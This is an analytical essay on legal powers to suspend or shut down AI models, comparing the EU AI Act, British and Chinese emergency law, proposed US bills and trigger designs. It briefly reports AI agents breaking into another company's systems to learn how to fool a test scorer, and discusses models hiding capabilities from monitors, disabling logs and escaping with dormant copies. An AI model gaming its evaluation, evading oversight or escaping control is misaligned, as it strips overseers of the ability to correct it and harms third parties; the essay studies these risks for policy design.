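The European Commission has the clearest mandate. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and Article 93 lets it ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Parliament and the member states' governments voted for this specific measure in 2024, so the Commission doesn't have to rely on a law about exports or suppliers.

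The European Commission's procedure under the AI Act is slower than a letter from the Commerce Department. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model through direct access, and open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. It must normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before it acts. In an urgent case it can act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission can ask for steps to reduce a systemic risk, but withdrawal need only be "necessary and appropriate", so the Commission could arguably act within days in an emergency.

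The EU would still have to learn of a problem in time to act. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the EU's voluntary code of practice, which gives developers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI took nine days in July to learn that its own agents were responsible for a break-in. The EU's AI Act also excludes from its definition of a general-purpose model any model used only for research and development before release, the stage when developers run many of their riskiest tests. A company that withdraws a model from the European market can also keep running it outside Europe, for example in Texas.

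Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers much broader powers. They can make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Damage to human welfare can include disruption to energy, money, communications or health services. The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, including confiscating or destroying property without compensation, so a minister could order a data centre to disconnect a customer or cut its own power. The measure must be proportionate and urgent, and existing law must be inadequate or too slow. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them.

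The act also covers an emergency that is "about to occur", so a minister could use it against an escaped model that has not yet hurt anyone, if the minister can explain how it is about to cause harm. But Parliament granted this power without choosing the measures, much as Congress would if it passed a clause allowing "any necessary measure concerning AI". The act is better than that clause because it has a time limit and a proportionality test, though a vote in 2004 is an old mandate for action against a modern data centre. British ministers did not use these powers even in the pandemic, so no precedent narrows them.

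China has done more than Britain to include AI in its emergency planning. Its Emergency Response Law divides crisis management into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery, and the national plan of February 2025 lists AI security, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, as an area for monitoring and prevention. In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. The guidelines recommend that companies monitor their models automatically and respond quickly when something goes wrong. Zhang and colleagues still consider China's preparation underdeveloped because existing rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems.

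A halt order would more likely rest on China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI. These let regulators suspend a service if the provider commits a serious violation or refuses to correct one, but they do not cover models that a company has not offered to the public. If a model escaped human control, officials might use the Cybersecurity Law, which lets them restrict network communications in a particular area during a major public-security incident, with the State Council's approval. That would also cut off everyone else in the area.

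## What would the proposed AI emergency laws authorize?

Several proposals in Washington would give an official a power designed for halting AI systems, so that nobody would have to stretch an export rule to do it. Two are bills before the U.S. House of Representatives. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would give that power to the secretary of homeland security. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, deals mostly with audits and incident reports, but its section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend a model. Anthropic has privately shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. Under that draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for the halt, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

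| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 (July text) | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One of four listed kinds of incident has occurred | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Near-term risk on the same scale, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape |
| Who decides | Homeland Security secretary, after consulting Commerce and the director of national intelligence | Commerce secretary | Federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request |
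| Measures | Any proportionate action, including shutdown | Suspending or restricting development, deployment or internal use | Blocking release or use |
| Duration | No limit | Up to 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | Not published |
| Notice to Congress | A report, with no deadline | Within 3 days | Not published |
| Court review | Federal appeals court in Washington; company must file within 60 days | Almost none for a provisional order; federal district court for a final one | Comes before the halt |
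| Maximum penalty for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million a day; up to 10 years in prison if willful | Not published |

None of these is law. The Kill Switch Act is in the House Homeland Security Committee, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in Energy and Commerce. Lieu wants his bill passed before this Congress ends on January 3. He will join the House Democratic leadership in January, Broadband Breakfast reports, so he will be well placed to reintroduce it if it fails. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities to press for safety rules on frontier models, but warns that divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. In *A plan for how the new Congress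 saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin sees some signs that kill switches could get that many.

### An order with no end date

The Kill Switch Act would let the secretary act once a "covered incident" has occurred. An incident is covered if an AI system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down, or hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. Behavior that the system's developer or operator did not intend also counts if it causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The broadest category is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

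Most of these require no harm. A model that switched off its own activity log would qualify before it had hurt anyone, so the bill avoids a weakness of Ackerman's design, which allows an emergency only after an attack. But the incident must already have happened. If engineers had good evidence that a model was about to copy itself out of the laboratory, the secretary would have to wait until the model disobeyed an instruction or concealed something.

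The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing. It applies to a company that offers such a system to others and took in at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The secretary must update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after. The secretary could therefore change which companies are subject to the power Congress approved, although the list of incidents would stay as Congress wrote it.

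The measures are open-ended too. The secretary could order "action proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". The bill's examples include requiring the company to stop the model from answering, end its users' access, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down. A court would easily find that Congress authorized those steps because they are in the text. An order to halt a training run would be more doubtful because it is not among the examples, and the secretary would have to rely on the words "may include".

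The proportionality test compares the order with the incident and does not account for the people who depend on the model. The bill directs the secretary to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and the possibility of moving users to a backup system when writing rules about shutdown mechanisms, but it gives no such instruction for emergency orders. A company that receives an order must warn its users as far as practicable, but the bill gives a hospital that receives such a warning no right to ask for an exception.

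The bill's largest omission is that it doesn't say how an order ends. It sets no expiry date, no test for when the secretary must lift an order, and no requirement that Congress vote on one, so every order continues unless someone stops it. The secretary must send Congress a report "upon" issuing an order, but the bill sets no deadline in days, so a secretary who reported two months later could claim to have complied.

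The company's deadlines are much stricter. It has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and it must obey the order in the meantime. The secretary then has five days to answer, and the request is treated as refused if no answer comes. The company could therefore lose its appeal within a week of the order without any explanation. It can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, and the text doesn't require it to wait for the secretary first. The automatic refusal therefore does little to get the company to court sooner, and mainly spares the secretary from giving reasons.

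The appeals court might also have little to base its review on. The bill does not require a written finding that explains the order to the company, and it sets no standard for the court to apply. American judges ordinarily ask whether an agency's decision was arbitrary, and they look for the answer in the agency's record. They could insist on a record here, but it would be better for Congress to require one, because officials who know they must explain an order in writing usually have to find reasons for it before issuing it.

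### How the FRONTIER clock runs

Under Section 8, the commerce secretary could act before anything has gone wrong, on finding that a company's development, deployment or internal use of a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The power covers any developer that has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, whatever the developer's revenue.

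The secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The company must first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary explains in writing that the danger is too close for that. The longest possible sequence would run as follows:

- **Day 0:** Commerce serves the provisional order, which takes effect at once.
- **Day 3:** The deadline for Commerce to send the order and its preliminary basis to four congressional committees.
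- **Day 10:** The company's last chance to apply for an expedited hearing.
- **Day 40:** The deadline for Commerce to hold the hearing and decide, if the company applied on day 10.
- **Day 45:** The provisional order lapses unless Commerce has replaced it with a final order.
- **Day 135:** A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless Commerce renews it.

A company can shorten this period by applying early, because the provisional order also lapses seven days after the hearing decision. If the company applied on day 1 and Commerce decided on day 11, the order would end on day 18 unless a final order replaced it. Commerce cannot issue that final order until it has ruled on the application. A failure to rule therefore disadvantages Commerce, whereas under the Kill Switch Act it disadvantages the company. Commerce can restart the 45 days with a second provisional order only if the facts are materially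 different.

At the hearing, Commerce must show the company everything it relied on and prove that "adequate evidence" supports the order. Anthropic had no comparable protection in June, when Commerce restricted Fable 5. But the secretary may choose the hearing officer, so the department would be judging its own order.

Commerce can renew a final order for 90 days at a time, with no limit on the number of renewals, if it makes a new written finding each time based on current facts. It must also rescind an order early if the risk has passed. These are good rules for prompting reconsideration, but they leave it to the official who issued the order. Under Section 8, Congress is notified of each renewal but does not have to approve it. Under Ackerman's escalator, an emergency that had lasted 135 days would already have survived two votes in the legislature.

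Section 8 is weakest on judicial review. A company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which may overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful. But no court may review a provisional order until a final order exists. If Commerce suspended a model for 45 days and then let the order lapse, the company ordinarily could not challenge the suspension in court, because there would never be a final order. The text makes an exception for claims that section 8 itself, or the secretary's authority under the act, is unconstitutional, but not for claims that Commerce misread the evidence.

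The restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, well short of 45, so if Commerce had imposed them through a provisional order, it could have lifted them without ever defending them to a judge. The public might not have learned the reasons either, because section 8 requires Commerce to publish final orders, renewals and rescissions, but not provisional orders. The penalties still apply from the first day. As the text is written, someone could face ten years in prison for willfully violating an order that no court had reviewed, and a defendant would surely argue that this denies due process.

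Some delay in court review is defensible, because a judge who paused an order on the first afternoon, before anyone understood the danger, could do great harm. But Congress could prevent that by barring courts from suspending a provisional order during its first week, while still letting them rule on it afterwards. A company would then have a remedy even if the order had already lapsed, and the secretary would know from the start that a court might check the evidence.

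Trahan released a summary of a revised bill on November 19. The revised bill would let states keep laws that are more protective than the federal act, whereas the July text would have overridden them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by November 29, so the only version with legislative wording is the July text, which bars review of provisional orders.

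### A limit that binds the president

Section 8 would also take powers away from the executive branch. Any federal official, "including the President", would have to rely on section 8 to limit a developer's use of a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An order that relied on some other law would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to block it. Another statute could provide authority only if it expressly referred to section 8.

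The clause responds directly to the kind of improvisation the government used against Anthropic. If a president invoked emergency economic powers to stop a model that might cause a catastrophe, he would be defying a limit set by Congress, and his power would be at its weakest under Justice Jackson's scheme from the steel seizure case. The clause also protects the rest of section 8, because an official could otherwise avoid the required written findings and 90-day limits by sending an export letter.

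The clause depends on the official's reason, though, and officials can choose which reason to give. After FRONTIER became law, Commerce could send another letter like the one about Fable 5 and say that the danger was serious but fell short of a catastrophe. Anthropic would have to prove otherwise without seeing the evidence. The clause helps a little by covering any action taken "in substantial part" because of a catastrophic risk, so it would still apply if officials had mixed motives. But the result is odd, because officials would face the strictest procedure when the danger was greatest and could keep using older, vaguer laws when it was smaller.

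The two House bills would also conflict, because the Kill Switch Act does not mention section 8. If Congress passed both as written, Homeland Security could still act against a model that had hidden its activity log, but it could not enforce a shutdown order issued mainly because a catastrophe was imminent. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence to either bill, and should do so before a vote.

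A future Congress could also get around the clause. In *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court noted that one Congress cannot force a later one to use particular words when it changes the law. A president might also claim that his constitutional powers as commander in chief let him act despite the clause. The clause would make that claim harder to win, but a statute can do little more than that.

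### Asking a judge first, and proposals without a text

Anthropic's draft uses nearly the same threshold as FRONTIER but gives the decision to a federal judge in Washington. Commerce could not order anything itself and would have to persuade the judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. No other federal agency could suspend the model.

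This achieves the separation of roles that Ackerman admired in the Roman dictatorship. It need not be slow, since federal judges can already issue temporary restraining orders within hours and, in urgent cases, before hearing the other side. Judges are less suited to deciding whether a model is likely to escape. They would depend heavily on Commerce's experts and the company's engineers, and the company would usually know far more about its own model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a rule that makes its products harder to halt, but its experience with Fable 5 also gives it a respectable reason to want one.

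On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a broader outline for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that it includes independent safety tests and government authority to block models that officials judge unsafe. It also suggests that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. Companies would meet these conditions routinely before going ahead. If the conditions worked, officials would need emergency orders less often.

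Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer are preparing another bill, the SAFE AI Act. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, Jacobs promises a "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger, along with civil penalties. The release also includes a promise of due process. When the sponsors published the outline on November 19, they were still asking experts to comment on the legislative text. Much will depend on that text, because the same description could fit the very different orders in the Kill Switch Act and FRONTIER.

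California may act separately. Its November 18 recommendations call for state safety standards and would allow emergency shutdowns, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. The recommendations are not yet a bill, but if the state adopted such a power, FRONTIER's exclusivity clause would not stop the governor from using it, because the clause binds only federal officials. The July bill limits state law on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, but not on shutdown orders. A company might therefore obey a federal order, win its hearing, and still be under a California order.

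### Would they have reached the Hugging Face agents?

Lieu drafted the Kill Switch Act before the break-in at Hugging Face became public. The published text has a drafting date of July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible. The timing may explain why the bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", which could exclude the July break-in because it began in a test.

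Broadband Breakfast raises a second doubt because the agents used a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill is about systems offered to third parties. That probably doesn't exempt the model. The requirement to offer a system to others appears in the definition of a covered company, and OpenAI would meet it through its other models. The definition of a covered system mentions only computing costs. However, the bill would not cover a laboratory that sold nothing and kept its only model to itself.

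The testing exclusion is a harder obstacle to applying the act. The best argument for applying it is that the bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment, and by July 11 the agents were inside another company's production systems, which are not a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the exclusion also covers "other" structured testing. That presumably includes tests that are not controlled, since red-teaming already covers those that are, and the agents were still trying to do well on OpenAI's test when they attacked. A court could accept either argument. The bill's purpose favors applying it, but an official would be relying on disputed wording in the very case that its supporters cite. A simple amendment could end the exclusion once a system affects anyone outside the test.

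FRONTIER has no such gap, since it covers development and internal use, and its definition of catastrophic risk does not exclude tests. The difficulty is meeting its threshold for harm. Baker Botts notes that the incidents AI companies have disclosed have not caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. But Commerce would need only a risk of such harm, and it could have argued that agents able to break into Hugging Face might next break into a hospital network. That argument might well have supported a provisional order on July 20, when OpenAI's staff traced the attack to their own system. A final order would have been harder to defend once the agents were no longer out of control.

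If Commerce had served a provisional order on July 21, the committees in Congress would have had a copy by July 24. If OpenAI had waited until July 31 to ask for a hearing, Commerce would have had until August 30 to decide. By then the hearing officer could have used METR and Redwood's corrected account of why the agents attacked.

Neither House bill would have helped during the attack. A FRONTIER order must name the developer and the model, and a Kill Switch order must go to the company responsible, but nobody had yet identified that company. Anthropic's draft would have had the same problem, and Commerce would also have had to convince a judge. The SAFE AI Act's "immediate danger" had passed by then, if the phrase has its usual meaning.

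The duties to report incidents might have made more difference. FRONTIER would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, including a loss of control, while the Kill Switch Act would give them 15 days. If Commerce had counted the agents' takeover of an internal server as a loss of control, and the 72 hours had started when OpenAI discovered it on July 5, the report would have been due on July 8, the day the agents began to break out. But FRONTIER does not define loss of control, and OpenAI did not think at the time that it had lost control, so a company in that position would probably have reported nothing.

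None of these bills deals well with a model that has already escaped. The Kill Switch Act allows orders only to the company that operates or sells the system. FRONTIER orders also bind anyone who knowingly acts together with the developer, but that does not include a cloud company that unknowingly rents computers to an escaped model. Section 8 restricts a developer's development, deployment and internal use, and a copy running on somebody else's account is arguably none of these.

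### What critics and sponsors say

The technology-policy analyst Adam Thierer has long made the general case against powers of this kind. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argued that people should be free by default to try new technologies, and that governments should usually deal with harms as they arise. His argument has some force against the Kill Switch Act's loss-of-control category, which could cover a chatbot that pursued a harmless but unintended goal. It has much less force against a shutdown after ten deaths, because the harm has already occurred. It also assumes that harms can still be remedied after they occur, which supporters of these bills doubt.

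Congressman Ted Lieu argues that AI is changing from a technology that answers questions into one that takes action, for example by moving money or controlling transport. His office also cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who told the BBC that the industry "has a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal." Lieu's co-sponsor Moran says the bill would keep people in control while letting innovation continue. That is possible, but TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports concerns about what would happen to businesses that rely on a model when the government switches it off. The bill would address this by having companies notify users and, perhaps, prepare backups.

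Obernolte defends FRONTIER by saying that it concentrates on the largest developers and the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). His co-sponsor Scott Franklin says that not every developer should face the same rules. This describes the audits, which become stricter as a company grows, but it fits emergency orders less well, since they could reach any company above the computing threshold, including one with no revenue. That reach seems right, because a small company's model can escape too, but it means the sponsors' defense does not cover the most drastic power in their bill.

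Industry groups have so far fought harder over state law than over shutdowns. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wants one national standard and has warned that rules "not calibrated for risk" could end up in court. At a December 1 panel in Washington, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued that Congress should build on the strongest state protections instead of overriding them (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That argument matters for emergency powers because a state could act when a federal secretary refused to.

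The August ruling that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticism supports a more serious civil liberties objection, that officials could use emergency powers to punish critics. The Kill Switch Act would make this easier, since it requires no published reasons and lets an order continue indefinitely. FRONTIER would make it harder, because the official would have to explain the order to Congress within three days and face a hearing. But the official could still take a critic's best model offline for up to 45 days without having to justify it in court.

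Others think all these proposals would come too late. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, and Common Dreams quotes Casar as saying Congress must prohibit AI "too powerful for humans to control". If he is right about the danger, an official who waits for a covered incident may find that the model no longer responds to the switch. But a ban would also have to define what it prohibits, and someone would still have to stop a company that broke it.

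## How should a trigger be written, and who decides that it is met?

A legislature that creates a triggered power can choose among four kinds of condition: harm that has already happened, an event on a list, a dangerous ability that shows up in tests, or an official's own finding that danger is imminent. The Kill Switch Act relies mainly on listed events, and FRONTIER on an official's finding. The choice affects how early an official can act, and companies and officials can get around each kind in different ways.

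### Four kinds of trigger

Harm is the easiest condition to check, but it is also the last to be met. Officials can count deaths and estimate damage, although a company may still argue that its model did not cause them. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that the EU's AI Act and SB 53, a California law on frontier models, mostly require companies to report an incident only after it has done harm. On their reading, SB 53 counts even the escape of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A law that used the same wording to trigger a halt would take effect just as late.

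A harm trigger can also miss damage that builds up from many small harms. At its peak, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual deepfake images an hour. No single image comes near the threshold that SB 53 and FRONTIER share, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. EU rules for financial firms address this problem by requiring firms to add together computer failures that have the same cause.

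A trigger based on total harm would create the opposite problem, because some harm from a very popular product never stops. OpenAI estimates that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. If that alone met the condition, the emergency would be permanent. Gomez and colleagues suggest looking for an abnormal change in the rate or severity of harm, as banks do with fraud losses.

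A trigger that lists specific events can allow earlier action. Gomez and colleagues would alert the authorities at once if a model helped someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, if its weights leaked, or if its developer lost control of it. They defend this approach for cases where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and the damage it causes. The World Health Organization treats a few diseases the same way.

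Companies can dispute whether a listed event happened, or avoid finding out by monitoring their models less closely. A list therefore needs to come with a duty to monitor. Officials can abuse an entry that is too broad, as the Kill Switch Act's "loss-of-control scenario" may be. Even a careful list has gaps. When Gomez and colleagues applied their own criteria, an autonomous agent pursuing the wrong strategy triggered only a lower-level alert, and an alleged plot to use the poison ricin triggered no international response. Because the team chose and scored the incidents itself, the exercise is more useful for finding bad wording than for predicting how often a trigger would fail.

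A capability trigger can apply earliest, before a model is released. Zhang and colleagues recommend that China require frontier safety policies, in which developers commit in advance to safety measures if a model crosses a stated threshold. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a voluntary framework of this kind in 2025. A model approaching a "yellow line" gets more protection and oversight, and crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on its development or release. For biological risks, the framework suggests tests such as WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions. A high score shows that a model contains dangerous knowledge, but people can reasonably disagree about whether the model could guide a novice through laboratory work.

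As of late 2026, these evaluations are not reliable enough to justify a shutdown by themselves. Mengesha and colleagues wrote in August that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that nobody can reliably confirm that a model has crossed one. The July break-in illustrates the problem, since the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the test's scorer. A model that can fool a scorer into raising its score could presumably also get it lowered.

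Developers can also choose easy tests, keep the results private or rewrite their thresholds. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without publishing the results. Mengesha and colleagues note that Anthropic's current safety policy makes any slowdown depend on whether its rivals take verifiable measures too. A worrying test result is still a good reason to inspect a model or limit access to it.

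An official's finding of imminent danger is the most flexible condition because it can cover threats that no legislator thought of. It is also the easiest to abuse, because the condition is the official's own judgment and a company can hardly disprove a prediction. If nothing bad happens after the halt, the official can say that the halt worked. The letter about Fable 5 showed how little a company can do when the government gives no details. The official should at least state the facts behind the finding so that others can check them.

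### How sure does the official need to be?

Waiting for certainty can be a mistake, because the harm may come first. A simple calculation shows how much doubt an official should tolerate. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, and C the cost of a mistaken halt. Let L be the loss that a justified halt averts, after subtracting what the halt itself costs. Halting then has an expected benefit of p × L and an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. The official should act if the benefit is larger:

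p × L > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + L)

Suppose a mistaken halt costs $2 billion and a justified one averts a loss of $50 billion. The threshold is 2/52, or about 3.8 percent. If an official issued 26 orders at exactly that level of risk, about 25 would be mistaken. The mistaken orders would cost $50 billion in total, the same amount the justified one would save. If some orders were based on stronger evidence, the savings would exceed the costs, and the share of mistakes would be lower.

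The threshold changes a great deal with the measure and the danger. All of these figures are assumptions:

| Situation | Cost of a mistake | Loss averted | Act if the chance exceeds | Mistakes per justified order at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day suspension | $2 billion | $50 billion | 3.8% | 25 |
| Same suspension, ended after 3 days if mistaken | $0.2 billion | $50 billion | 0.4% | 250 |
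| 30-day suspension for a smaller danger | $2 billion | $5 billion | 28.6% | 2.5 |
| Cutting off a region's electricity | $50 billion | $50 billion | 50% | 1 |

A law that allowed a suspension only when catastrophe was "more likely than not" would imply that a mistaken suspension is as bad as the catastrophe. That standard makes sense for cutting off the electricity but is too strict for switching off a chatbot for a few days. A legislature should therefore set a separate standard for each measure.

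If most orders near the threshold are mistaken, reducing the cost of each mistake matters more than making officials a little more certain. Quick review can do this. In the example, if a review ended each mistaken suspension after 3 days instead of 30, the 25 mistakes would cost $5 billion instead of $50 billion. The review must also be accurate, because wrongly releasing one dangerous model could cost as much as the reviews save.

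Compensation moves some of the cost of a halt from a hospital or small business that relied on the model to the public the halt was meant to protect, though it does not reduce the total. This gives people who might lose from a mistaken halt more reason to agree to the power beforehand. It would be sensible to pay customers first, and to pay developers only if they had met their own safety duties, since otherwise the government would be insuring them against their own carelessness.

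Making a halt easy to reverse also helps, but Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat brings back the original danger, and that an escaped system may have left dormant copies on other devices. Officials should therefore make it easy for customers to get service back, perhaps from an older model, but should want evidence before they release the suspected one.

A serious weakness of the formula is that the official supplies the numbers. If a secretary claims that a halt would avert a $5 trillion loss, the threshold drops to about one chance in 2,500, and the secretary could probably defend halting almost any frontier model. The formula also assumes that the official must act now or never, when an hour's investigation might settle the matter at little risk. Repeated false alarms also do harm, because people stop taking later orders seriously. The legislature can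 limit abuse of the formula by deciding in advance which measures are acceptable for each level of harm, leaving the official to estimate only how likely the harm is.

### Who should make the finding?

Experts are better at estimating the danger, which takes technical knowledge. Deciding how much disruption to accept means choosing whose losses matter most, and that choice belongs to elected representatives. An expert panel could report publicly on whether a model was likely to escape, and leave elected representatives to decide what the country should risk to prevent it. Many of the best-qualified experts work or have worked for AI companies, so the law would also need rules on conflicts of interest.

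A single minister can act fastest, and voters know whom to blame. But one person may panic or hold a grudge. Requiring several officials to agree reduces that risk, although it also makes it more likely that the government will fail to act. Suppose that each of three officials would recognize a real danger 90 percent of the time and raise a false alarm 20 percent of the time. If their judgments are independent, the three rules compare as follows:

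| Who must agree | Real dangers recognized | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 90% | 20% |
| Any two of three | 97% | 10% |
| All three | 73% | 1% |

Requiring two of three officials to agree works better than relying on one official on both counts, while requiring all three to agree misses more than a quarter of real dangers. But the advantage of two out of three depends on the officials being independent. Three officials who read the same briefing, or who can all lose their jobs if they displease the president, are not much better than one.

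A judge, as in Anthropic's draft bill, is more independent but would depend on the two sides' experts. An automatic rule, like Gruetzemacher's circuit-breakers, requires no decision during the emergency. He recommends circuit-breakers for accidental loss of control, such as when many AI agents interact too fast for people to supervise. He would design them so that operators could reset them quickly.

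An automatic rule is also open to attack, because anyone who learns what triggers it can trigger it on purpose. Such a rule suits a brief pause in one data center far better than a national shutdown. Gruetzemacher's framework excludes detection and verification, so it leaves the hardest part of designing the rule unresolved.

### A judge with 24 hours

Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act, which the US Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, already combines several of these decision-makers. It lets the government take over and liquidate a failing financial company if ordinary bankruptcy would endanger the financial system. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, would run the liquidation.

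For most companies, a takeover under the U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination* first requires a written recommendation backed by two-thirds of the serving members of the Federal Reserve's board and two-thirds of the FDIC's board. The boards must assess, among other things, whether a private rescue is likely and why bankruptcy would not work. The Treasury secretary must then consult the president and make seven findings, including that the company is in default or in danger of it, and that its failure would seriously harm financial stability.

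If the company's directors consent, no court is involved. If they refuse, the secretary must petition the federal district court in Washington under seal, and anyone who recklessly reveals the petition faces up to five years in prison. The company gets a hearing, and under the U.S. Code the judge must rule within 24 hours of receiving the petition. If the judge misses that deadline, the petition is granted automatically and the liquidation begins.

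The judge also has a narrow role, reviewing only whether the secretary was arbitrary in finding that the company was a financial company and was in or near default. The judge does not review the finding about financial stability, which is the main reason for using emergency powers. If the judge rejects the petition, the secretary can amend it and file again immediately. If the government wins, the company can appeal within 30 days, but no court can pause the liquidation in the meantime.

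The secretary must explain the decision to congressional leaders and two committees within 24 hours of the takeover. The FDIC must report within 60 days and publish its report. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, must review the decision. The takeover can last up to three years, with limited extensions.

The government appears never to have used Title II. It did not use it when three large regional banks failed in 2023, according to GAO's *Financial Company Bankruptcies*. Two of them had no parent company, so the law did not cover them. Silicon Valley Bank's parent could have qualified if its bankruptcy had threatened financial stability, but it went through an ordinary bankruptcy. The case studies in the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Sixth Report Pursuant to Section 202(e) of the Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform* (2025) concern bank receiverships and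 the collapse of crypto firms rather than uses of Title II.

Nobody knows whether a judge could understand a giant bank's finances in a day, or how often petitions would succeed because the judge ran out of time. It is also unclear whether higher courts would let a company lose its property without a judge's ruling.

The best available evidence that several officials can agree quickly comes from a related power, the systemic risk exception, which lets the FDIC give unusual help when a bank fails. It also requires the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary to act together, in consultation with the president, but it does not involve a court. Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday, March 10, 2023, and the secretary approved the exception that Sunday.

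They had an easier task than officials would under Title II, because they were giving help that people wanted. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes similar uses in 2008, including a partial guarantee of $306 billion of Citigroup's assets that never paid out. None of these cases shows how quickly the same officials would agree to take over a company fighting them in court.

An agency's readiness to use a power can also deteriorate when the power goes unused. In 2023 the FDIC's inspector general made 17 recommendations after finding that the agency had not consistently focused on preparing for a Title II takeover. By March 2025 the FDIC had completed seven, and its officials told GAO that planned staff cuts might affect the timing of the rest.

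An AI law could borrow the 24-hour deadline with some changes. Granting the petition by default is easier to defend for a suspension than for a liquidation, because a company can switch a model back on, while a liquidation can rarely be reversed. An escaped model could do a lot of damage in a day, so the government might need a brief hold while the judge reviews the petition. The judge should also be able to examine the evidence of danger, because bank regulators can tell from a company's accounts whether it is running out of money, but no comparable record shows whether a model is about to escape. If the recommendations came from two cabinet secretaries whom the president could fire, requiring both would add little independence.

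### Preparing without agreeing on a threshold

Mengesha and colleagues argue that disputes over thresholds can block action altogether. They cite a 2014 experiment on climate tipping points by the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, in which groups tended to cooperate when they knew fairly precisely where the danger point was, and to fail when its location was very uncertain. The result is most relevant to governments that each hope others will bear the burden of slowing AI, and less relevant to a single minister, who can suspend a model without a rival's cooperation.

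They think it is easier to prepare the ability to respond, because a government can do that without first agreeing on how likely a given crisis is. Their pilot study offers some support. They ranked government capabilities under several strategies, such as avoiding harmful side effects or insuring against the worst cases, and most strategies produced nearly the same order. The ability to mobilize institutions and act jointly with other countries ranked near the top almost every time.

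The main exception, which matters for emergency halts, appeared when the team counted only capabilities that could stop a crisis outright. Mobilizing institutions was then decisive in just 4 percent of scenarios, and containing a deployed model came first, at 32 percent. Governments may therefore find it easy to agree on a contact list and much harder to agree on a shutdown power. These figures are only suggestive because they come from the same small set of ratings as the pilot's other results.

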